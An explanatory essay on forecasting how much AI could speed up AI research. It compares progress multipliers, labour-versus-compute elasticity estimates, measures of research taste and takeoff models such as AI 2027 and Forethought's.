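Newman's point holds up well before full automation. The Next Web reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic had run into what it called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Claude was writing so much code that human review had become the limiting step.

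### Discoveries that humans could never make

With a multiplier of 100, AI achieves in a year what would take humans a century. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI may eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. The multiplier for such a discovery would be infinite, and they say they "aren't sure how to handle this conceptually".

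In the *AI 2027* scenario, the progress multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. *AI 2027* suggests reading this as a sort of average over fields where the multiplier is 1,000, much higher, or infinite. A literal average that included an infinite value would itself be infinite, so the million is better understood as "extremely fast" than as a measurement. *AI 2027* also says the story would go much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000.

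The calendar estimates have a related problem. If humans could never reach a milestone, the human-only time is also infinite, and infinity divided by infinity is undefined. The method therefore works only for progress that humans would eventually make by themselves, and it becomes unreliable well before that limit. For the step from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, the 80 percent range for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but it is hard to see what evidence could show how much a fixed group of researchers would achieve in a million years.

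The AI Futures Model avoids the division, because its equations have no need for human-only years.

### What Anthropic measured in 2026

Even a low multiplier is hard to measure, since no company runs a second version of itself without AI. The closest thing to a measurement from inside a leading company came in September 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures didn't show a sustained twofold acceleration of development attributable to AI. The company also judged the model to be far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic had reached much the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast.

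These statements are compatible with the early part of *AI 2027*. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the scenario had AI speeding up software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. Anthropic's threshold may also be stricter than it sounds. If its "pace of development" includes progress from additional compute, and compute accounts for half of overall progress, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. A software multiplier of 2 or 2.5 would then fall short of the threshold.

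The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads grew much faster than the pace of research. Raj reports that the share was still below 1 percent in February, and by August it had risen to 26 percent. Kwa's formula helps explain why this rise didn't double the pace. Even if the research Claude led needed no human supervision, research labour would rise by a factor of only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35.

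Newman wanted a list of research activities like the one behind Anthropic's figure, to show whether speedups were spreading beyond coding. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic produced the figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic should probably have the result checked, since it used its own AI to measure how much work its AI does.

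Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks to assess whether it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Anthropic says external testing was consistent with its own conclusion.

A later, closer study may have found a higher figure. Globaia, an educational website, reports that METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, unreleased models' scores and staff interviews, and found that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. This needn't contradict Anthropic, because models can improve faster for reasons other than AI help, such as more chips, and progress on well-specified tasks may differ from overall progress.

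Small polls are also still a problem. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a staff survey to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 16 people took part. That is twice as many as Kokotajlo and Lifland had for their estimate of the value of research taste, and the staff were at least judging a model they had used.

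## What extra speed and extra copies are worth when compute is fixed

A company that has automated its research can use its chips to run many AI researchers or fewer, faster ones. Modellers disagree about how much faster researchers and more researchers each add to progress, and about how much either can add if the company gets no more chips for experiments.

### Why thirty researchers can't replace one who is thirty times as fast

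Suppose a project has ten rounds, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Each round takes a day of thought, then a day-long experiment that uses all the company's chips. One researcher needs 20 days. If she thinks thirty times as fast, all her thinking takes eight hours, and she finishes in just over ten days.

Thirty researchers at ordinary speed can't start one round until they have finished the previous one. Unless they can divide up each day's thought, the project still takes them 20 days. They can run a second project at the same time, using the chips on the days when the first team is thinking, but the chips have no room for a third. The thirty researchers therefore finish two projects in 21 days. The fast researcher also needs almost 21 days to do two projects one after the other, because the experiments take 20 days however quickly she thinks. But she has the first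 result after ten days and can use it in the second project.

In a real company, the chips are rarely idle. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe chips running one team's experiments while another team writes code. Making researchers faster or adding more of them therefore doesn't allow more experiments of the same size, so the researchers have to make experiments smaller, waste fewer of them or choose better ones. For this reason, Kokotajlo and Lifland value a thirtyfold increase in everyone's speed at only a factor of about 7.

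### Two ways to count the same workforce

Modellers can apply the parallelization penalty to the number of workers alone or to all the labour, including the part that comes from speed.

Forethought's starting workforce has 30 AI copies per human, each running at 30 times human speed. With an exponent of 0.5, a modeller who treats this as 900 parallel workers gets 900^0.5, or 30 times the original useful labour. A modeller who counts speed in full and applies the exponent only to the number of copies gets 30 × 30^0.5, or about 164 times, which is more than five times the first figure for the same AIs.

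Forethought uses both methods in the same paper. To estimate the initial jump in the pace of research, Davidson and Houlden count speed in full, then take a square root because experiment compute stays fixed, so thirtyfold speed makes progress 5.5 times faster. The 30 copies also get a penalty exponent of 0.6, so they add a factor of only 2.8, for a total of about 15. In the simulation that follows, they convert all improvements into parallel copies and apply the 0.6 exponent to all of them. Treating the starting workforce the same way would have given a jump of 7.7. The median they settled on, 8, is close to this, but they chose it to be cautious.

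| Forecast | Treatment of speed and copies | Value of 30 copies at 30 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, initial jump | Counts speed in full and penalizes copies | Software progress 15 times faster |
| Forethought, later growth | Converts speed into copies and penalizes everything | 7.7 times faster, if applied to the initial jump |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Estimates each separately, 7 for speed and 3 for copies | 21 times faster, before adjusting for quality and diversity |
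| AI Futures Model | Penalizes all coding labour | 30 times the useful coding labour, before compute limits |
| Kwa | Leaves AI labour out | No effect |

In the AI Futures Model, the choice matters less than the gap between 30 and 164 suggests, because experiments limit what coding labour can achieve. With the earlier illustrative weight of 0.7 on compute, a 30-fold increase in useful labour multiplies experiment throughput by 2.3, and a 164-fold increase multiplies it by 3.2.

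Forethought used a formula to get values of 5.5 for extra speed and 2.8 for extra copies. These are close to the 7 and 3 that Kokotajlo and Lifland got from a small poll and brainstorming, and both groups value speed about twice as much as copies. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the exponents in Forethought's formula are also largely based on judgement.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

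A company can run fewer copies of an AI at higher speed or more copies at lower speed. To produce a token (a word or part of one), a chip has to read the whole model from memory, along with a record of what each copy has been working on. Copies on the same chip can share one reading of the model, so running more of them together produces more tokens in total, but each copy waits longer for its next token.

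AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* calculates two extremes for a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 of the specialized chips it projects for 2027. In one, each chip serves 440 copies and must read 5 terabytes of model and 11 terabytes of records per step, which it can do about 45 times a second. In the other, each group of ten chips serves only ten copies and must read 5.3 terabytes per step, which it can do 1,350 times a second.

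| | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Few fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making the copies 30 times as fast reduces their number by a factor of 440, which cuts the company's total output by 93 percent. The company can't run many more copies than it had at the slower speed, because they wouldn't fit in the chips' fast memory. It also can't make the copies much faster than this, because spreading the model over more chips would mean waiting for the chips to communicate.

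Which extreme is better depends on the method of counting. If the penalty applies to all labour, only total output matters and the slow copies always win. If speed counts in full, the fast copies win whenever the penalty exponent is below about 0.56. At the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.5 they are worth about 1.4 times as much as the slow ones, whereas at Forethought's 0.6 the slow ones are worth about 1.3 times as much. So two estimates that look nearly identical favour opposite ways of running the same chips. (This ignores experiments, which would leave the fast copies waiting for more of their time.)

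AI 2027 assumes a compromise between speed and number of copies, with an average of around 300,000 copies thinking at roughly 20 times human speed. It predicts a shift towards speed in 2028, when extra copies will add less and companies will have hardware designed to run AIs faster.

A company can also combine several copies into one faster worker. When Kokotajlo and Lifland count 200,000 copies as 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed, each agent uses four copies on average. In the simplest case, the copies try the same task in parallel and the agent keeps the best attempt. The 30 therefore measures how fast an agent finishes tasks, not how fast it thinks or writes, and it excludes time spent waiting for experiments.

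AI researchers and their experiments also compete for the same chips. In AI 2027, the leading company uses 6 percent of its compute to run AI researchers throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises to 35 percent by the end of the year. A larger share for researchers would give the company more labour than it could use and take chips from experiments.

### What better software adds

Forethought cites Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute brings 1,000 times as many copies, which think four times as fast and are significantly more capable.

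If these gains multiply, copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for capability. On a logarithmic scale, half of the improvement goes into copies, a tenth into speed and two fifths into capability. Nobody knows whether effective compute divides this neatly.

The choice between the two ways of counting seems to matter mainly at the start. With an exponent of 0.5, a combined factor of 4,000 in copies and speed multiplies useful labour by 63 if everything counts as parallel and by 126 if speed counts in full. This is a twofold difference, while the difference for the starting workforce is more than fivefold. If Greenblatt is right, converting later speed gains into copies, as Forethought does, is therefore a fairly small distortion, though converting capability into copies could be a much bigger one.

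### What five researchers expected

The most direct evidence about thirty fast copies of every colleague is the survey of AI company employees behind one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers. It dates from March 2024 and had only five respondents. According to Forethought, their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. (Kokotajlo and Lifland give the lowest answer as about 1.5.)

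Forethought, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, doubles this to 10 for software alone. The respondents also estimated individual benefits, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. The product of these estimates had a geometric mean of 14, or 28 for software. Some of the benefits probably overlap, which would make the product too high.

As Kokotajlo and Lifland quote the question, respondents were to assume that compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, so the question wasn't quite about fixed compute. Respondents might have given lower answers for a company whose compute stayed fixed.

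### A company with fewer and slower researchers

In a thought experiment that Forethought describes, Greenblatt and Lifland consider a frontier AI company with a thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking a thirtieth as fast, but with the same number of chips. If its progress would be far slower than today's, labour matters a great deal, which suggests that 30 times as many researchers at 30 times the speed would make progress far faster. Forethought takes this as a reason to expect a large speed-up but doesn't quantify it.

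The argument assumes that gaining labour helps about as much as losing it hurts, but whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The table uses the standard formula with equal weights for labour and compute. It counts speed in full and applies a penalty exponent of 0.5 to the number of copies, so useful labour rises or falls by a factor of 164.

| Elasticity of substitution | Many fast researchers: progress is faster by | Few slow researchers: progress is slower by |
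|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 | 12.8 times | 12.8 times |
| 0.87 (AI Futures Model) | 7.8 times | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 83 times |
| 0 | No change | 164 times |

The two effects are equal only at an elasticity of 1, which Forethought assumes. At lower elasticities, the few slow researchers would make very little progress and the many fast ones would add little. Someone who finds it obvious that the slow company would make little progress may have noticed that labour and compute are complements, which makes a software intelligence explosion less likely.

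If staff and chips are strong complements, a sensible company will choose its spending to keep them in balance, just as a shoe factory makes equal numbers of left and right shoes. That would explain why today's companies might have exactly the amount of labour beyond which more stops helping, which defenders could otherwise call a strange coincidence. We could then infer little from today's balance about the value of 164 times as much labour.

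### The case that compute won't hold research back

Davidson argues that a lack of experiments will slow research but not stop it. In the Forethought paper, he and Houlden point out that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Companies have bought far more chips in recent years, but leading models have also become far more expensive to train, so the number of these experiments a company can run has barely increased. Software has improved rapidly anyway. Davidson and Houlden also expect improvements made after the main training run to depend much less on experiments. For these reasons, they lowered their estimate of r only from 4 to 3 to account for fixed compute.

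History is a limited guide here, because no company has had anything like a 900-fold increase in labour with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total staff of frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but compute was growing too. A constant number of large experiments may have been enough for that many researchers but not for a sudden, much larger influx of AIs.

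Kokotajlo and Lifland add that AI companies pay their best researchers enormous salaries, although the same money could buy chips. This suggests that excellent researchers remain valuable when compute is scarce. It is weaker evidence for the value of having more researchers, because a company that pays so much for one person presumably doesn't think thirty ordinary researchers could do the same work.

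Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and some tests need a lot of compute. If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling however many AIs the company adds.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two conflicting estimates of the elasticity, both based on what companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought a lot more compute per employee in response. They compared these changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

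On this measure the elasticity is 2.58, so a 1 percent rise in wages relative to compute prices goes with 2.58 percent more research compute per employee. At that elasticity, the formula behind the table above implies that multiplying useful labour by 164 would multiply research effort by about 57.

But researchers may care more about how many experiments they can run near the size of a leading model than about raw compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with research compute divided by training compute. The price of an experiment then rises over time, because each one has to be larger, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour adds nothing when compute is fixed.

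They also varied the data and the method:

| Data or method | Elasticity, labour and compute | Elasticity, labour and frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for possible bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

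Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but this is true only of the right-hand column. Calculating compute prices differently is enough to move the left-hand estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, the threshold that determines whether research effort has a ceiling. With a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could be on either side of 1.

The right-hand column has a worse problem because companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assume a constant number of frontier-sized experiments, so experiments per employee vary only with the number of employees. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

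The level of the ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 90 percent share for experiments at OpenAI in the same year, which implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for training, rather than a third as much. The categories may not match exactly, and a ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't bias the elasticity. But a 27-fold difference between two published figures for the same company and year is a reason to doubt that the ratio stayed constant at four companies for a decade.

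The data for the left-hand column are better, but they don't settle which column to believe. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of leading models shouldn't change the answer, but doing so changes it completely.

### No better estimate in 2026

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the September 2026 review by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. The review lists no other attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute. Kwa's 2026 estimate of 0.5 or higher is for substitution between coding and other research work, not between labour and experiment compute.

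Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining human researchers, AIs and experiments. They propose measuring only how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. This would be easier and would help track progress from year to year, but measuring a small change at today's mix of labour and chips can't show what happens with 900 times the labour. They also ask AI companies to publish their spending on experiment compute by research area and over time. They found no public data on the compute that companies use to run AI researchers.

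Tadepalli, writing a month later, accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves this out of his model. His conditions for an intelligence explosion therefore cover only whether AI labour can replace human labour, not whether the company has enough chips to test its ideas.

A company short of chips could also learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this in their count of frontier-sized experiments. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in a leading model from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. The factor doesn't affect their results if it stays constant, as it would if AIs were no better than humans at such predictions. If AIs kept getting better at them, the number of useful experiments would grow without any new chips. That growth would come from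 the AIs' better judgement, which extra speed or copies would not automatically provide.

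## Whether quality can be converted into numbers, and how far it extends

A model that counts better judgement as extra copies, as Forethought's does, may misrepresent much of the progress after full automation if better judgement can do things that extra copies can't. Kokotajlo and colleagues give research taste its own scale, but must then say how far it extends beyond the best human.

### The case for counting workers

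Modellers know roughly how many people worked on image recognition and how fast its software improved, but nobody has a comparable record of research taste. To apply the image recognition record to AIs, modellers have to express AI labour in the same unit as human labour. They can count a smarter AI as two copies of an older one without assuming that two older copies could do everything the smarter AI can.

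In Forethought's equations, a modeller can enter quality as labour, as compute or as a separate factor and get the same trajectory, provided the conversion rate is right. For example, under the Cobb-Douglas formula, halving the compute an AI needs per experiment has the same effect as doubling experiment compute, which at α = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling labour.

Forethought also estimated r without converting gains in intelligence into an equivalent number of AIs, counting only reductions in the cost of running them. It began with the same 1.4 for image recognition and lowered this to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency may cut the cost of running an AI by only two to four times. Because companies have other ways to cut this cost, such as sending easy tasks to smaller models, Forethought then raised the estimate to between 1 and 2, which implies that progress could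 accelerate even if AIs got no smarter.

### Where the exchange rate breaks down

The exchange rate gives strange numbers for large improvements. With Forethought's median p of 0.3, doubling the pace of research takes ten times as many workers, making it ten times faster takes about 2,200 times as many, and making it a thousand times faster takes ten billion times as many.

Forethought expects the best human researcher to be worth "much more than 30 average human researchers". The eight researchers whom Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed thought a company of its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as a company of its median ones. At p = 0.3, the median company would need about 450 times as many staff to keep up. No company has added that many staff to make up for lower quality, and it seems unlikely that the last few hundred thousand people would help.

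If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, it may be impossible to express research quality as a number of extra workers. In the AI Futures Model, with the illustrative weight used earlier, unlimited coding labour raises experiment throughput only tenfold. A superintelligent AI researcher has about 14 times the taste of the best human, so no number of extra coders could match its contribution. Forethought assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which allows quality to be converted into a number of workers. Below 1, counting quality as labour also subjects it to the limit on how much labour can raise throughput. The AI Futures Model instead multiplies throughput by taste, so that limit does not apply to gains in taste.

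### Measuring progress down or up

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result, as in the 700-fold saving for GPT-2. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this measuring "down". Measuring "up" means asking how much more compute the old algorithm would need to match the new result. This is much harder, because someone would have to train a model with an obsolete algorithm on an enormous amount of compute.

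The two measures agree if the new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every level of performance, but they can differ greatly if it scales better. Suppose an old algorithm's error rate is 1/C^0.1 and a new one's is 1/C^0.2, where C is training compute, and a company has a million units of compute. The new algorithm matches the old one's best result with 1,000 units, so measured down it is 1,000 times as efficient. The old algorithm would need a trillion units to match the new one's best result, so measured up the new algorithm is a million times as efficient.

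Kokotajlo and Lifland think the difference can be effectively infinite. They say Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study chess for billions of years and never be as good as the top chess engines. If research is like this, no amount of extra time or labour from weaker researchers would match a sufficiently good one.

The Carlsen example is less decisive than it looks. Carlsen can't enlarge his brain, whereas a company can use more compute to train a larger model with the old algorithm. Also, people who play chess far worse than Carlsen wrote the engines that beat him, and AI researchers are similarly supposed to build successors more capable than themselves.

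Davidson allows for new capabilities by doubling r. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this adjustment is too small, because a new method may produce abilities that older methods couldn't reach even with unlimited compute and data. In the example with the two error rates, doubling r would be exactly right, since reaching a million takes twice as many doublings as reaching 1,000. If the old algorithm's performance levelled off, no factor would be large enough. Replacing the doubling with a factor of 3 would raise Forethought's median r from 1.2 to about 1.8.

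They derived their median r of about 4 from assumptions rather than measurements. They assumed that it would take 10 years of human research to reach a median-level AI researcher and 5 more to reach a superhuman one. Going from 10 years to 15 is about 0.6 doublings of effort, and they took the gain to be about a factor of 5, or 2.3 doublings of output. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4. If the second stage takes 10 years rather than 5, r falls to 2.3. Their objection to Davidson's factor may well be right, but their alternative relies on a guess about how long humans would take.

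### A researcher from 140 quadrillion Earths

The AI Futures Model avoids this conversion by measuring AIs against the spread of human talent. If s is the number of standard deviations above the median researcher, and taste keeps growing as it does among humans, then

taste = 3.7^(s/3.1)

At s = 9.3, the level of a superintelligent AI researcher, this gives 3.7³, the factor of about 51 mentioned earlier.

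No human is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, so Kokotajlo and colleagues define the level by imagining endless samples from the process that produced the company's researchers, such as researchers at the same company on parallel Earths. They find the AI's percentile in this imaginary population and convert it into standard deviations using a normal distribution.

The table shows how many Earths this takes on average, if each has one such company with 1,000 researchers.

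| Researcher | Standard deviations above the median | Taste, relative to the median | Earths needed to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at one company | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Best of a thousand companies | 4.8 | 7.4 | 1,000 |
| Best of a million companies | 6.0 | 12.6 | 1 million |
| Ten times the taste of the best at one company | 8.6 | 37 | about 170 trillion |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 9.3 | 51 | about 140 quadrillion |

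The definition assumes that human talent has no upper limit. If there is a limit, an AI above it is better than every possible human, so its percentile is 100 and its distance from the median is infinite. The claim that such a researcher would choose experiments 51 times as well comes from the formula for taste, since the bell curve describes only how rare she would be.

A survey of twelve people gives Lifland some evidence for the formula within the human range. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, the factor per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top should equal the one from the median to the top. The median ratio of the first factor to the second was 1.01 if respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind, so the formula fits well. Lifland recommends taking the result with "a huge grain of salt". Even a perfect survey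 would cover only the first third of the distance to a superintelligent AI researcher.

Kwa, commenting on the model, said he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. Lifland replied that the model's upper limit on taste slows its growth, and that the formula is a good approximation around the human range. This doesn't really answer Kwa, who was asking about a level far outside that range, where small changes to the formula have large effects. If each standard deviation above the best human multiplied taste by 1.25 instead of about 1.5, the superintelligent AI researcher would have about 15 times as much taste as the median. With a factor of 1.75, it would have about 120 times as much.

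### How much room there is above the best human

Kokotajlo and Lifland think AIs at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at selecting experiments. On the AI Futures Model's scale, without its limit on taste, such AIs would be more than 19 standard deviations above the median.

They argue from how research taste varies among people. The best researchers at a leading company have about three times the taste of their median colleagues. Those colleagues probably have at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, who is far better than an average person. If the best people were close to a limit, these differences would shrink towards the top, but they show no sign of doing so.

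Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the best possible human is about as far above today's geniuses as the geniuses are above their more ordinary peers. They reason by analogy with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. They suggest that with a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have perhaps ten times the taste of today's best. Human minds are also only a small part of all possible minds, and AI designers can vary more than the features that differ between people, including the brain's size, structure and way of learning.

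The argument that researchers could be better than the best human is persuasive, since it would be a strange coincidence if the best human alive were also the best researcher possible. How much better they could be is much less certain. On the lognormal scale that the AI Futures Model later adopted, the best researcher across a million companies has only 3.4 times the taste of the best researcher at one company, rather than ten times. The tenfold figure requires either a distribution with a fatter tail or a much wider pool of people. Going from ten times to 1,000 times depends on minds unlike ours, for which the human distribution is no guide. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this part of their reasoning highly speculative and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

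### Judgement that goes out of date

Measuring research taste on a single scale also assumes that an AI with 51 times the median researcher's taste keeps that advantage as the field changes. One reader of the AI Futures Model objected that taste becomes outdated. If so, the gap between an AI and the best human depends partly on how recently each has seen results from the problem at hand.

One clear advantage of an AI is that it can learn from far more of other people's experiments than a human can. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that language models can predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, because they can absorb countless papers and results. A possible objection is that an AI can learn from the existing literature only once. After that, new lessons have to come from new experiments, and the value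 of extra reading or thinking depends on how well old lessons carry over.

Nobody has measured how fast research taste goes out of date. If it lasts for years, the objection hardly matters, because the AIs will have trained successors by then. But during an intelligence explosion, the field might change as much in a month as it now does in several years, and taste would go out of date that much faster.

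### Tests that compare AI's choices with people's

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to test AI research taste directly. The easiest way is to check whether AI makes the same choices as experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They then selected 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear preference. They estimate that another researcher would agree with that preference 77 percent of the time. The best AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most of the others did little better than chance.

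*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals with the papers that human researchers later wrote. The AIs reached only 18 percent of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers, and 26 percent at matching the literature they cited. The AIs often identified the right topics and methods but seldom the concrete approaches people pursued.

Neither kind of test can identify superhuman taste, because an AI with better taste than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) avoids part of the problem by treating human authors' choices as preferences rather than correct answers. *IdeaTaste* addresses it by having experts review proposals without knowing who wrote them. The experts gave their lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared. This suggests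 that the AIs were choosing poorly rather than spotting opportunities others had missed, although the experts were still judging promise rather than results.

The study of future directions also found that different AIs share some preferences that the human authors don't have. This is another reason to doubt that numbers can replace quality, since extra copies with the same preferences will tend to make the same mistakes.

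### Tests that compare AI's predictions with results

Experiments provide a standard that doesn't depend on human opinion. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known benchmark results and asked AIs which idea had done better. GPT-5 chose correctly 61 percent of the time. A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on past outcomes, reached 77 percent. An AI seems able to learn at least this part of taste from records without much compute.

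In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked AIs to predict the size of a change's effect as well as its direction. They had AIs propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, with half of the changes intended to make the score worse, and then ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, the best predictor, got the direction right 82 percent of the time and explained about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). It predicted large effects to be about 60 percent of their actual size.

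These scores have a maximum, like the task fraction, but they show how much an AI could gain from perfect foresight. Under a simple statistical model that Bansal and colleagues use, an AI that ranks a list of ideas and picks its favourite gets √R² of the gain available from the best idea. For Opus 5.5 that is 70 percent, so perfect foresight would improve its choice by a factor of only about 1.4. If this holds for frontier research, an AI can't reach 51 times the median's taste by choosing better from the same list. It has to think of much better experiments or learn much more from each one.

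### A test with no maximum score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the full version of the test whose preliminary results led Lifland to raise his estimates. An AI designs a series of experiments on a problem, such as selecting training data, and a second AI writes the code and runs them on a single H100 chip. The second AI is always the same, so the first AI's coding ability doesn't affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight problems, and the best human attempt on each problem became the baseline.

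Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the AI reaches in 20, the AI has twice the expert's taste. This measure is close to how taste works in the AI Futures Model, and the measure has no built-in maximum. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03 and Opus 5.5's was 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading AIs doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

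On the AI Futures Model's scale, a superintelligent AI researcher has about 14 times the taste of a company's top human. If the expert baseline stood for that top human and the recent trend continued, AI would go from 2.3 to 14 in less than eight months. Jaffe and Sherburn did a more careful calculation of this kind. When they put their rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, the chance that progress accelerates through taste alone rose from 51 to 88 percent. They describe the result as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

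Progress in the same runs looks slower when measured by the final score. The ratio of the AI's score to the expert's doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Once an AI has beaten the expert, the compute multiplier records how quickly the AI matched the expert's result, so it mostly measures down. The final score at a fixed budget is closer to measuring up. Its slower growth is the opposite of what we would expect from Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument. But the score is measured in points, and each further point may be harder to gain. A proper upward measure would require giving the experts more chip time until they matched the AI's best result, but their budget ended at 40 hours.

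*TasteVal* also provides some evidence that a company can improve quality by paying for extra thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, its taste rose by a factor of 1.38 and the cost rose by 53 percent. The 95 percent range for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain. Even if the gain is real, it equals about six weeks of recent progress, which is far too little to substitute for a much better researcher.

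The AIs were not better than the experts at everything. The strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to classify 540 of the AIs' final submissions by originality and found none with a genuinely new component. The human submissions had none either, so the test may be too short, or its problems too ordinary, to reward the kind of invention that very high taste would require.

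All eight problems have clear scores and give quick feedback, and the AI doesn't choose which problem to work on. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators predicted that people will build tests like this first and improve AIs on them, because they are easier to scale than tests based on human judgement. AIs could then develop much better taste for problems with quick answers than for other problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the scores, and they might also have done worse without them.

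## Whether progress accelerates after full automation, and where it stops

Better AI researchers find improvements faster, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, so progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", a claim that Cunningham and colleagues quote and dispute. The models differ on which effect is stronger and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

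### One scale for three models

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their two takeoff models by dividing the time the progress multiplier takes to double by the time its previous doubling took. If this ratio is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. With a little algebra, Forethought's model can be compared using the same ratio.

With compute fixed, the workforce model and the taste model both reduce to

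percentage growth rate of S ∝ S^(k−β)

where S is software efficiency and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent k is how many times the progress multiplier doubles when software efficiency doubles once. In the workforce model k is p, with a median of 0.3, and the gain comes from extra workers. In the taste model k is m, with a median of 0.248, and the gain comes from better choices of experiment.

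The multiplier therefore doubles once for every 1/k doublings of software. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−k) times as long as the one before, so 1/k of them together take 2^((β−k)/k) times as long as the previous 1/k. Since r is k/β, this simplifies to

ratio = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is 1. The ratio can't fall below one half, however high r is, because doubling the multiplier would only halve the time to the next doubling even if improvements never got harder to find.

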